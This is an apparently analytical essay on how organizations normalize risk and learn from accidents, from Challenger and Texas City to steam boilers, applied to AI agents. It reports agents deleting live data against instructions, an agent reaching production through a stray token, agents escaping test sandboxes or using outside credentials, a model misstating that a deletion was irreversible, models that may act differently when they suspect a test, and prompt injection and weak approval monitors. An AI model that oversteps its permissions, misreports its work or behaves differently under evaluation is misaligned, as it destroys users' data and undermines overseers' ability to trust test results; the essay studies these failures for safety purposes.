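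NASA had known about problems with the shuttle's O-rings for years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through the agency's records to find out why it had kept flying, and published her account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that people had mostly followed the rules while changing their idea of what was safe, which she called the normalization of deviance. She had expected to find managers who broke safety rules to keep to the schedule.

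The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. When engineers inspected the boosters from the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, they found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They ran tests, which showed that a ring with much deeper damage would still seal the joint. There was also a second ring behind the first. So they decided that some erosion was acceptable, and later flights with similar damage seemed to confirm this.

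In January 1985, after the shuttle's coldest launch so far, engineers found that gas had got past the first of two O-rings in a booster joint. NASA relied on the second ring and kept flying. That spring, gas burned through a first ring and damaged the second one too. NASA then formally restricted launches because of the problem, but waived the restriction for every flight through Challenger's last.

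Vaughan found the same sequence again and again:

1. Engineers saw a sign of danger.
2. They officially acknowledged that the risk had increased.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. NASA launched the shuttle.

Each safe return then became part of the evidence at the next review. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that it was too cold to fly. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains that the burden of proof had reversed by then. Engineers had once needed to show that a launch was safe, but now they had to prove that it was unsafe, and they didn't have enough data.

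The successful flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle mission, and 24 missions without a loss are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of up to about 12% per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, reported that some NASA managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000.

NASA made a similar mistake 17 years later. In October 2002, insulating foam broke off during the launch of the shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and there was little investigation. A few months later, foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return and killed seven more astronauts. Investigators then recommended 29 changes, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Desai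 attributes the different responses to NASA counting the Atlantis flight as a success.

### Why surviving makes people bolder

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who worked with Madsen on the airline study, had earlier tested this reaction in experiments. In one, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to keep driving when a dust storm might damage it. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive on more often than the others. They already knew the odds, so the earlier luck added no information about the danger, but it made the danger feel smaller.

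In another experiment, people judged a manager whose space mission had narrowly avoided disaster through luck. They rated the manager about as highly as one whose mission had gone well, and much higher than one whose mission had failed, even though all three had made the same decisions.

How a near miss is described can change how careful people are afterward. In later experiments about hurricanes, Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague found that people took fewer precautions after a storm that had done no damage. People took more when the description made clear how close the damage had come, for example by mentioning a tree that had fallen just short of something valuable. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway could accurately say that the customer had all its data. It could also have said that three months of records survived only because of a backup meant for fires and floods. If the experiments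 are a guide, the second description would make other customers more careful.

Real organizations behave similarly. In March 2000, a Southwest Airlines jet landed too fast at Burbank, California, crashed through a metal barrier at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. The crew had made a steep, fast approach that pilots called a "slam dunk." According to Georgetown University, such approaches had worked before, although the runway was short for that type of plane.

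An agent's unchecked guesses can produce the same false confidence. Suppose each guess has a 1% chance of destroying something important. If 1,000 companies each let an agent make 69 such guesses, about 500 of them will have no accident. Their records will be perfect, but their next guess will be as dangerous as the first. The other 500 will have had at least one accident and may become more careful. The lucky companies are more likely to give their agents wider access, so companies that haven't learned from an accident will tend to take on the most risk.

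Dahlin and colleagues call a good result from a bad process a "spurious success" and suggest that organizations learn more slowly where such results are common. When they wrote, the risk of dying in a car accident had halved over 25 years, while hospitals had made little or no progress in reducing deadly errors. Spurious successes may help explain the difference. AI agents seem closer to hospitals, because their reckless steps often end well.

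### The 737 MAX and the limits of the idea

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Barkett and colleagues describe how a series of small decisions led to the crashes. Boeing designed MCAS for rare situations, then gave it more power over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor. Its staff assessed each change and judged it acceptable. Boeing employees also did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the aviation regulator, the FAA. FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers who objected.

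Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) report in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing argued a similar system had worked well in one of its military tankers, but the system in the airliner was different in important ways, and nobody had told the pilots. A company that gives an agent control of hospital equipment because it has done well at office work would be making the same kind of argument.

The same fault had also struck the same plane on another flight the day before the first crash. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the motor that was moving the nose, and they landed safely. The airline sent the plane out again the next morning, and it crashed with 189 people on board. Afterward, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.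 The second crash happened before the software was ready.

Barkett and colleagues treat Boeing's MCAS failure as a case of normalization, but it only partly fits. In Vaughan's account, people sincerely believe their actions are safe. Kroll and colleagues instead emphasize business pressure, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. That looks more like what Vaughan called the "amoral calculator," a company that knows about a risk and decides it is worth taking.

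Liability and insurance should help with agent companies that weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of preventing them, because these companies will become more careful if accidents cost them more. But a company that honestly believes its agents are safe will see no reason to change, because it expects no accidents to pay for. Someone needs to challenge that belief, such as an inspector who doesn't answer to the people trying to ship the product.

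### Are AI companies doing the same thing?

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, argued in December 2025 that companies are treating the absence of a successful attack on their AI systems as proof of security. His main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page. Nobody knows how to prevent this reliably. Rehberger argues that companies nevertheless let AI output trigger important actions, and drop human oversight over time "because 'it worked last time.'" Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes this argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) and wonders whether anyone will care before an attack does serious economic harm.

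Rehberger's description fits accidents as well as attacks, and many people who use agents will recognize it. But the passages Willison quotes are observations about the industry and don't measure how much companies' oversight has changed.

Barkett and colleagues, writing in September 2026, make a broader case. They identify four things that helped cause the Challenger disaster, the 737 MAX crashes and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and argue that all four are present at the leading AI developers:

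- **Pressure to produce.** Developers compete with one another, and the United States competes with China.
- **False assurance from success.** Developers treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety.
- **Information that doesn't travel.** Safety researchers may know about problems that never influence the people who decide on releases.
- **Weak outside oversight.** Developers largely write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies.

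The list is plausible, but much of the evidence for it is indirect. For example, Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof at AI companies has shifted as it did at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this are from 2018 or earlier, before today's agents existed, and concern what an AI race might do, so they can't show what has happened inside a company since. Their most concrete recent evidence is OpenAI's report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. The report shows that OpenAI's containment failed, but it would be evidence of normalization only if OpenAI had seen smaller escapes before and decided that they were acceptable.

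Barkett and colleagues chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them well, so all three are disasters. Many organizations work under commercial pressure, rely on past success and never have a disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the process works, not how often it ends badly. They also admit that "consistency is not proof," since the signs they see at AI companies are also consistent with organizations that are learning under difficult conditions.

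One proposed test of whether AI developers are learning or normalizing risk is to look at when and how they revise their published safety policies. If they are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety. If they are normalizing risk, the policies should get looser after competitors make progress. The test is a good idea but hard to carry out, because a competitor's new model is often also new information about safety.

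A more direct test, following Vaughan, would need a case where a company set a standard for its agents, an agent fell short of it, and the company accepted this because nothing bad had happened. Public documents rarely show all three. The closest example may be Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about two months before the PocketOS deletion, after recording that the model had misused a token. This resembles the first steps in Vaughan's sequence. But the model's system card doesn't show that Anthropic considered the behavior safe because it had been harmless so far, and the model was more careful than its predecessor in some tests, which was a legitimate reason to prefer it.

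The argument that AI developers are coming to accept known flaws as normal rests mostly on analogy. The analogy is strong enough to justify looking for evidence, most obviously in developers' internal records of past incidents and release decisions.

### From Replit to PocketOS

Following a single kind of accident can show whether companies learn. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not undo the deletion, but he tried and recovered the data.

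Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within days, the company began automatically separating the database an agent works on from the one customers use. It also promised easier recovery from backups and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

The separation was a good fix by the standards of the research on forgetting, because it is part of the product and doesn't depend on anyone remembering the accident. It also doesn't depend on the agent obeying instructions, which the agent had failed to do.

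But Replit's fix, which stops an agent from damaging live data through the connection it has been given, would not have saved PocketOS. PocketOS already kept its test environment separate from its live data, but a stray token let the agent reach the live data anyway. It needed a more general rule, that an agent should not be able to find any route to live data that it does not need.

Other companies' agents made related mistakes in the meantime. Also in July 2025, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, tried to create a folder for a user's files. The command failed, but the agent assumed it had worked and destroyed files by moving them to a place that did not exist. A few months later, a user of Antigravity, another Google coding product, asked the agent to clear a project's temporary files, and it erased an entire drive. So even within one company, a fix for one product does not necessarily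 protect people who use another. Reports of similar losses continued into autumn 2026. Tom's Hardware covered the loss of a television season's edit in October, and a report of a law professor's lost files followed in November.

These repeats show that no fix reached everyone who needed it. They could have happened even if agents became less likely to delete things between 2025 and 2026, because people were giving them far more work. If use grew tenfold and the risk per task fell by 80%, the number of accidents would still double. To find out whether fixes spread, someone would have to compare the rate of the same mistake in different products before and after a well-known accident, using records that only the developers have.

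### Changes inside companies

Amazon is one of the better-documented examples of a company changing its rules after its own agent caused an outage. In December 2025, engineers at its cloud business let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, fix a problem in a live system. The agent deleted and rebuilt the environment, which interrupted a service for 13 hours, the Financial Times reported in February 2026. Amazon called this "user error, not AI error," because an engineer had broader permissions than expected. It nevertheless began requiring a second person to review access to live systems.

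Amazon's explanation may be correct, but companies often blame whoever was nearest to an accident. Dahlin and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on industrial accidents. Investigators had originally blamed operators for 70–80% of them, but a re-examination put the figure at 30–40%. If a company decides that an accident was the user's fault, it has less reason to ask why its agent chose such a drastic solution. In this case the new rule was sensible whoever was to blame, because a second reviewer can catch a bad decision by a person or an agent.

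In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that after several outages, Amazon's retail business would require senior engineers to approve changes that junior colleagues made with AI. Amazon disputed how much AI had contributed to the outages. The rule would slow people down every day to prevent rare accidents, and research on forgetting suggests that a company will relax such a rule as its memory of the outages fades.

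Approval rules can also lose their effect while they are still officially in force. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. That could mean most requests were harmless, or people had stopped reading them. Anthropic was worried enough about the second possibility to offer a mode in which another AI model screens the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. In Anthropic's tests, the screening model missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

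It's hard to say whether that change was learning or normalization. Anthropic noticed that a safeguard was failing and replaced it with one that doesn't become less effective with repetition. But it also stopped asking for human approval of many actions because approval had become a formality. Telling which it was would require comparing how many harmful actions get through under each system, including those that tired users used to approve.

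Changes by the makers of tools that agents use may spread furthest. Prisma blocks destructive commands from any agent it detects, which protects its users from agents made by Replit, Google, Anysphere and any other company, even one that has learned nothing from its own accidents. Railway's 48-hour delay does the same for its customers. The railroads that Dahlin and Baum studied needed outside agencies to carry lessons between companies. A few widely used databases and cloud services could do part of that job for agents, but they can protect only what passes through their own systems, and no comparable service protects a folder on a laptop.

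## Whether preventing small accidents prevents large ones

Safety researchers have argued since 1931 about the common-cause hypothesis, the claim that small and large accidents share causes, so that preventing the small ones also prevents the large ones. If it is false for AI agents, a company could learn from every database its agents delete and still be unprepared for an accident that kills people.

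### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked in the insurance industry, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He estimated that of every 330 workplace accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich argued that all three kinds mostly have the same causes, so companies should study the many small accidents instead of waiting for a large one.

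*Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) points out that Heinrich counted any injury a company reported to its insurer or the state as "major", and only first-aid cases as minor. His ratio is therefore of little use for predicting deaths. Nobody has found his original records, and he changed his description of the 330 accidents between editions without explaining why. In the first edition he said they had the same cause, in the second that they were "of the same kind", and in the third that they also involved the same person. The ratio also doesn't fit every kind of accident. Manuele gives the example of a builder who steps backward into an open hole on the tenth floor. If the ratio applied, the builder would have a 10 in 11 chance of being unhurt.

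People have drawn two separate claims from the triangle. One is that the ratio is stable, so halving the number of small accidents would halve the number of large ones. The other, the common-cause hypothesis, is that small and large accidents share causes. If a factory has 1,000 minor injuries and one death a year, and bad gloves cause half of the minor injuries, better gloves would change the ratio to 500:1 without preventing the death. But the death might still share a cause with some of the other 500 injuries. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) found that researchers had often confused the two claims by counting accidents and then drawing conclusions about causes.

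### Tests of shared causes

Wright compared causes directly in a test she published with Tjerk van der Schaaf in 2004, using 240 incidents at one British railway company. Of these, 17 had killed or injured someone, 25 had only damaged property, and 198 were near misses. She assigned each incident one or more causes from a list of 21, such as inattention, fatigue and poor maintenance, and checked whether each cause made up a similar share of the total at all three levels of severity. Only three differed significantly: training, procedures, and mistakes in working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. Wright considered this qualified support for the common-cause hypothesis.

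The test could easily have missed real differences, because the 17 most serious incidents had only 78 causes among them. Technical faults made up about 5% of those causes but 14% of the causes of near misses. For a group of factors that included training and maintenance, the shares were about 13% and 6%. Both differences would have passed the usual test of statistical significance, but Wright used a stricter one because she was making several comparisons. The company had also investigated its serious accidents in more depth, which may explain some of the differences.

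*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007), a later study of Dutch trains that passed red signals, found that accidents and near misses had the same pattern of causes. That makes sense, because a driver can miss a signal for the same reason whether or not another train is in the way.

Shared causes are less likely when the events are of different types. Wright discusses a proposal by the safety researcher Andrew Hale to draw a separate triangle for each type of event, and to look for warnings only among near misses that could have ended badly. A study of 371 blood transfusion errors supports Hale's view. It found no significant difference in causes between errors that harmed patients and near misses that could have done so, but events with no ill effects had clearly different causes. A Finnish study provides evidence against the hypothesis, finding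 that 20 fatal accidents had a different mix of contributing factors from 79 other serious ones. Wright objects that the second group included accidents that had only seemed potentially serious.

### Injury counts and deaths

As minor workplace injuries became less common, severe ones did too, but much more slowly. Between 1993 and 2016, the US rate of recorded workplace injuries fell from 8.5 to 3.0 per 200,000 hours, but deaths and life-altering injuries did not fall by a similar amount, according to EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle*. Manuele found the same pattern in insurance claims between 1999 and 2003, when claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000. Some of the fall in minor injuries may be because fewer were reported.

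The largest study here supports part of Heinrich's idea. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, used records from 27,466 American mines between 2000 and 2012, which had 668 fatal events. They tested whether a mine's less severe events in one year predicted a fatal event there the next year. The table gives the factor by which each additional event multiplied the chance of a fatal one:

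| Additional event | Unadjusted | Adjusted for hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Injury without lost days | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |

Large mines have more accidents of every kind, so the adjusted figures are more informative. After the adjustment, only near misses and disabling injuries still predicted deaths, although Moore and colleagues warn that the adjustment may hide part of a real effect.

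The mines' near misses were dangerous events, such as fires, explosions and roof falls, that mines have to report even when nobody gets hurt. Roof falls made up 73% of them. By contrast, handling materials caused about a third of the injuries that made workers miss days of work and nearly half of the disabling injuries, but it was not among the ten most common causes of death. Disabling injuries may therefore predict deaths mainly because badly managed mines have more of both.

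This study can't settle whether small accidents help predict catastrophes. It counted a 2010 explosion that killed 29 miners as one fatal event, the same as an accident that killed one. It also didn't compare causes. Yorio and Moore (2018) explained in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, an earlier paper using the same data, that they were testing only whether the triangle exists.

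### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. Workers restarting part of the refinery had pumped far too much liquid into a tower while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed through an old vent stack that was open to the air, and the vapor caught fire. All of the dead were contractors in or near temporary trailers close to the stack.

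The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, reported in 2007 that BP had underestimated the danger because its injury rate was low. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker studied all five of BP's American refineries and reached the same conclusion. BP had paid attention to personal safety, such as preventing falls and vehicle accidents, and had wrongly taken its improving injury rates as evidence of good process safety, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions.

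Earlier research had given reasons to doubt that injury rates reveal this kind of danger. In unpublished work that Wright describes, Hale found that almost all the injuries that led to lost working time at a Dutch chemical plant happened during activities such as walking around or using the stairs. A 1993 study of chemical plants found no correlation between such injuries and leaks. Wright fairly objects that this study counted accidents and did not compare their causes. But a manager can use the injury rate to judge the risk of an explosion only if the two are correlated, whatever their causes.

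Texas City also had smaller failures like those that led to the explosion. The Chemical Safety Board found eight serious releases from the same stack between 1994 and 2004. Workers had also overfilled the tower during most of its recent startups, and BP had not investigated those startups as near misses. As with the damaged seals before the Challenger disaster, people had repeatedly seen the problem without a catastrophe. So Texas City is strong evidence against using minor injuries to judge the risk of a disaster, but it does not refute the common-cause hypothesis, because investigating the earlier releases and startups might have prevented the explosion.

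### Which precautions for agents carry over

A company that uses agents could make BP's mistake by counting only permanent data losses. Suppose its agents wrongly delete 50 databases a year, and ten of them can't be recovered. The company adds backups, and permanent losses fall to zero. The agents still wrongly delete 50 databases a year, but a manager who looks only at permanent losses may decide that the agents are ready for work where mistakes can't be undone.

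Backups help with a severe accident only if the harm comes from missing information. If an agent erased a hospital network's medication records, a backup could save lives, but only if staff restored it within hours rather than the two days PocketOS waited. But a backup can't make private records secret again after an agent has published them.

Narrow permissions carry over to large accidents much better, but they help less when the job requires dangerous access. The workers at Texas City had to pump liquid into the tower to do their job. An automatic cutoff could have stopped them from overfilling it, and a flare could have burned off the overflow safely. An agent doing the same job would need similar protections, built into equipment it can't change.

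Even giving every agent narrow permissions doesn't guarantee safety. Kroll and colleagues point out that accidents can happen when every part of a system works as its designers intended. For example, one agent might reduce a plant's cooling to save energy while another raises production. Together they could overheat the plant, though each stayed within its own limits.

Confirmation steps are useful when an action looks dangerous and the person approving it has accurate information and time to check. A request to delete a live database may stand out, but a request to keep pumping for another ten minutes looks routine. A supervisor at Texas City who relied on the faulty gauge could have approved each step and still let the tower overflow. Confirmation steps would therefore prevent some severe accidents, but they are a poor substitute for a cutoff that doesn't depend on anyone noticing the danger.

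### Changing what the model tends to do

A precaution that blocks only one command can also be too narrow. Ezell and colleagues point out that faults in an agent's training and design can produce whole classes of incidents. Suppose an agent could destroy live data in ten equally likely ways. Blocking one would prevent at most 10% of these accidents, and fewer if the agent looked for another way when blocked. Halving the model's general tendency to override limits would prevent about half of these accidents, and might also help when the agent controls a pump.

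Changing a general tendency is harder, and critics who expect superficial fixes doubt that developers can do it reliably. Such changes can also have side effects. Ezell and colleagues describe a 2025 update that made an OpenAI model flatter its users. By their account, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together.

Recent tests by Anthropic suggest that a developer can reduce such a tendency quickly. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate an agent from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2. The rate fell by about 92% between Mythos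 5, which AISI was testing in July 2026, and Mythos 5.2, which came out that November.

These test results are better evidence about severe accidents than a fall in lost databases would be, because they measure whether an agent exceeds its limits, not how much harm follows. Using credentials from outside the sandbox also resembles what the PocketOS agent did with a stray token. But the tests measure only one kind of bad behavior, and others may not improve with it. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, an intermediate version, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

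Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, the 3.1% figure understates how often it would break the rules in ordinary use. For example, if it suspected a test in half of the scenarios and never broke the rules in those, its rate in the other half would be 6.2%. If it suspected a test in 90% of scenarios, its rate in the rest would be 31%, and most of the improvement since Mythos 5 might not be real. In a separate test by AISI, a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, though it may not have believed that it was.

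Suspecting a test could also make a model more reckless, because in replays of AISI's July test, Mythos 5 often decided on weak grounds that its targets weren't real. In that case, 3.1% would be too high an estimate for ordinary use. Anthropic concluded only that the suspicion makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict. The company could find out which effect is stronger by checking how often the model uses credentials that nobody gave it when it does real work for customers.

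## Technologies whose early accidents did and did not build safety practice

Industries usually take decades to turn their accidents into safe practice, so tests of one developer's models over a few months can't show whether this will happen. Steam boilers, electricity, airlines, nuclear power and cars all had costly accidents early on and later became much safer.

These examples favor the optimists, because people usually draw safety lessons from technologies that ended up safe. Asbestos is cited less often. Doctors had firmly linked it to lung disease by 1930, but American use kept growing until 1973. Even the successes can mislead, since an industry that took 70 years to adopt safe practices still counts as a success. It therefore helps to look at how long each change took and what triggered it, and to compare countries that handled the same technology differently.

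The table covers the United States, and counts years from roughly when commercial use began:

| Technology | Accidents and their visibility | Who bore most of the loss | Main safety practice | Years taken | Before it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Several explosions a year, many of them notorious | Passengers and crew | Federal inspection, 1852 | About 45 | No |
| Factory boilers | Well over 100 explosions a year in the 1880s, mostly local news | Workers and owners | Engineers' code, 1915 | About 100 | No |
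| Electricity | Fires, with no good national count | Property owners and fire insurers | Product testing, 1894 | 12 | Yes |
| Airlines | Few crashes, but often front-page news | Passengers, crews and airlines | Federal licensing and investigation, 1926 | 12 | Yes |
| Nuclear power | One severe accident, watched worldwide | The plant's owner and its customers | Operators' institute, 1979 | 22 | No |
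| Cars | About 1.5 million deaths, mostly one or two at a time | Drivers, passengers and pedestrians | Federal standards, 1966 | About 70 | No |

### Steamboats

Steamboat travel on the Mississippi and its tributaries grew about 36-fold between 1825 and 1851. Figures in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) show that the risk of dying in a boiler explosion fell by 86% per mile traveled over the same period. But travel grew so much that yearly deaths from explosions still rose, from about 30 in 1825 to about 150 in 1851. AI incidents may be following the same pattern, since the index by Trout and colleagues shows them falling per unit of use as their total number grows.

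Steamboat builders achieved most of that fall without any effective law. Boilers usually exploded at or near a dock. The pumps that fed them water ran off the engine's main shaft, so they stopped when the boat did, and the water could get dangerously low while the fire kept burning. In the years before 1852, many boats added a separate pump, called a "doctor", that worked while the boat was docked. This is good evidence for the optimists, because builders and crews improved the boats through trial and error.

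Steamboat boiler operators were slow to learn why boilers exploded. After the steamboat Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60 people, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boiler explosions. Its researchers spent five years on experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew about it. The findings reached a wider audience in 1849, when the government printed 10,000 copies of a new report that included long extracts from the institute's report.

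Early steamboat safety laws did little. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but each law applied only to travel within that state, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Congress passed a law in 1838, soon after an explosion on the Moselle killed 151 people near Cincinnati. It didn't specify what inspectors should check, and their only income from the job was a $5 fee from the boat owner for each inspection. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because the owners often had too little money to pay them. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of the law on safety.

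The 1852 law worked much better. It created a federal inspection service and required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Inspectors also licensed engineers, and every boat needed a safety valve in a locked case. The main estimate by Langlois and colleagues implies that explosions per mile fell by about 65%. They also projected that, if the earlier trend had continued, boats would have needed more than seven extra years to become as safe as they were in 1853. Other improvements around the same time, including the new pumps, may explain part of the difference.

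A run of disasters also prompted the 1852 steamboat law. An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, states that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the law passed. Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply fewer than 400 deaths on the western rivers in 1851 and 1852 combined, so that toll looks too high, even allowing for explosions elsewhere. Still, Congress was reacting to individual disasters, even though the risk per mile had been falling for decades.

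### Factory boilers in three countries

France regulated boilers before any had exploded there. Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* describes how the government set its first rules in 1823, when the country had only about 200 steam engines. It later added a formula for how thick a boiler's walls had to be. Britain already had thousands of boilers, and their owners didn't want inspectors in their factories.

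British boiler owners had little to fear from the law. Recorded explosions rose from two in the first decade of the nineteenth century to 483 in the 1860s, partly because people kept better records and used more steam. But injured workers almost never won damages. Inquest juries usually returned verdicts of accidental death, and the engineer William Fairbairn thought many owners took these as permission to keep neglecting their boilers. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, quotes a boilermaker who told Parliament in 1871 that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion."

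Fairbairn and other Manchester manufacturers started a private inspection service in 1855, partly to give the government no excuse to inspect them. Insurers soon took over most of this business. One charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and only 3 shillings to insure it. In the 1860s, France and Britain both had about six explosions a year for every 10,000 boilers, but insured British boilers had only about two. Fressoz attributes this to better inspections. The insurers' engineers came up to five times a year and tracked corrosion as boilers aged. France had set good rules for new boilers, but its officials came only once a year and looked only at the outside.

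Bartrip is more doubtful. Fewer than 20% of British boilers had independent inspections in 1870, and the companies that paid for them were probably already more careful. An insurer could refuse to renew a policy, but it couldn't stop a factory from using a dangerous boiler. Boilermakers had also begun to replace wrought iron with stronger steel. The gap between six explosions and two therefore overstates the effect of inspection. But deaths did fall in the 1870s, when Britain had little law on boiler safety and Parliament did not yet require an official report of every explosion.

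The United States had the same kind of insurer but a much higher rate of boiler explosions. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866 and had 2,500 boilers under its care by 1869, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. Between 1882 and 1892, about 20 of every 10,000 American boilers exploded each year, compared with 4.9 in Britain, 4.8 in France and 2.2 in Germany. Fressoz partly attributes this to the many cheap American boilers in remote sawmills, where hardly anyone checked them.

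Inspections probably helped those who bought them. Fitch reports in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that inspectors found about 1.7 million defects in American boilers in the decade to 1915, and that more than 10% of these were dangerous. Insurers spent about half of their premiums on inspection. But they could do little for uninsured boilers, which included most of those on locomotives. Locomotive boiler explosions were common, and Fitch reports that they became noticeably rarer after federal regulators took charge of how railroads designed, built and inspected the boilers.

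Thousands of American boilers exploded before one much deadlier explosion led to codes for building them safely. More than 2,000 exploded in the 1880s, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). By 1885 ASME was considering common methods of testing boilers, but it did not yet have a code for building them. On March 10, 1905, an old backup boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then appointed a five-man board to write a boiler law, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. ASME published its own national code in 1915, over the protests of some boilermakers.

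### Electricity

Fire insurers had a strong reason to care about bad wiring, because they generally had to pay for fire damage regardless of its cause. At the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, small fires kept breaking out in the building that displayed electric lights. The city's insurers brought in a young electrical inspector, William Henry Merrill, according to a company history, *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*.

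Merrill ran his first test at a new laboratory on March 24, 1894, with $350 of equipment and modest support from two insurers' organizations, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, whose mark now appears on billions of products. Thomas Edison had opened his first central power station only 12 years before Merrill's test, and fewer than one in ten American homes had electricity in 1907. Most people therefore bought their first electrical appliances after testing had begun.

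Electricity also spread slowly. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite research showing that electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first station to make factories noticeably more productive, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. That delay gave the people who tested electrical equipment and wrote safety codes time to catch up.

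Electrical safety testing by Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is the best example of ordinary losses leading to safe practice without a catastrophe, but a disaster still played a part. In December 1903, a fire that began at a stage light killed about 600 people at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago, where the fire extinguishers were worthless. UL began labeling approved products in 1906, partly in response to the fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*. It's hard to know how many fires UL prevented because nobody kept a good national count of electrical fires in the 1890s.

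Trout and colleagues present UL as a model for insuring agents. Insurers are paying for some agent accidents under existing policies, as they did for electrical fires. But many are now excluding AI from their coverage, which removes their reason to test agents.

### Airlines

American airlines carried only about 6,000 passengers in 1926, the year Congress required the government to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate crashes. Leading aviation companies had asked for this law because they couldn't persuade a frightened public to fly just by promising to be careful, even though their own planes and pilots were at risk.

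Independent investigation took much longer. In 1935, an airliner crashed in Missouri, killing US senator Bronson Cutting. The federal agency that investigated the crash also ran the radio beacons that guided pilots. It put most of the blame on the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the agency. Congress created a separate Air Safety Board in 1938, but the government abolished it two years later. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes today, began work in 1967 and became fully independent in 1975.

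Arnold Barnett of MIT and his colleague Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide had a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed each time they boarded a plane between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, the chance was 1 in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower.

Accident investigations are only part of the reason flying became safer, because engines, radar and pilot training also improved. But investigators often showed what needed improving. After the 1974 crash near Dulles Airport that led to NASA's confidential reporting system, the FAA required airliners to carry an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground.

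Lawsuits probably mattered less, because for decades a treaty limited what airlines normally owed for a death on an international flight to about $8,300. But airlines had other reasons to be careful, since a crash destroyed an expensive plane, scared away passengers and usually killed the pilots. Pilots therefore had a strong reason to report hazards and refuse unsafe flights. Nobody who builds or sells an AI agent faces a comparable risk when it deletes a customer's files.

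### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

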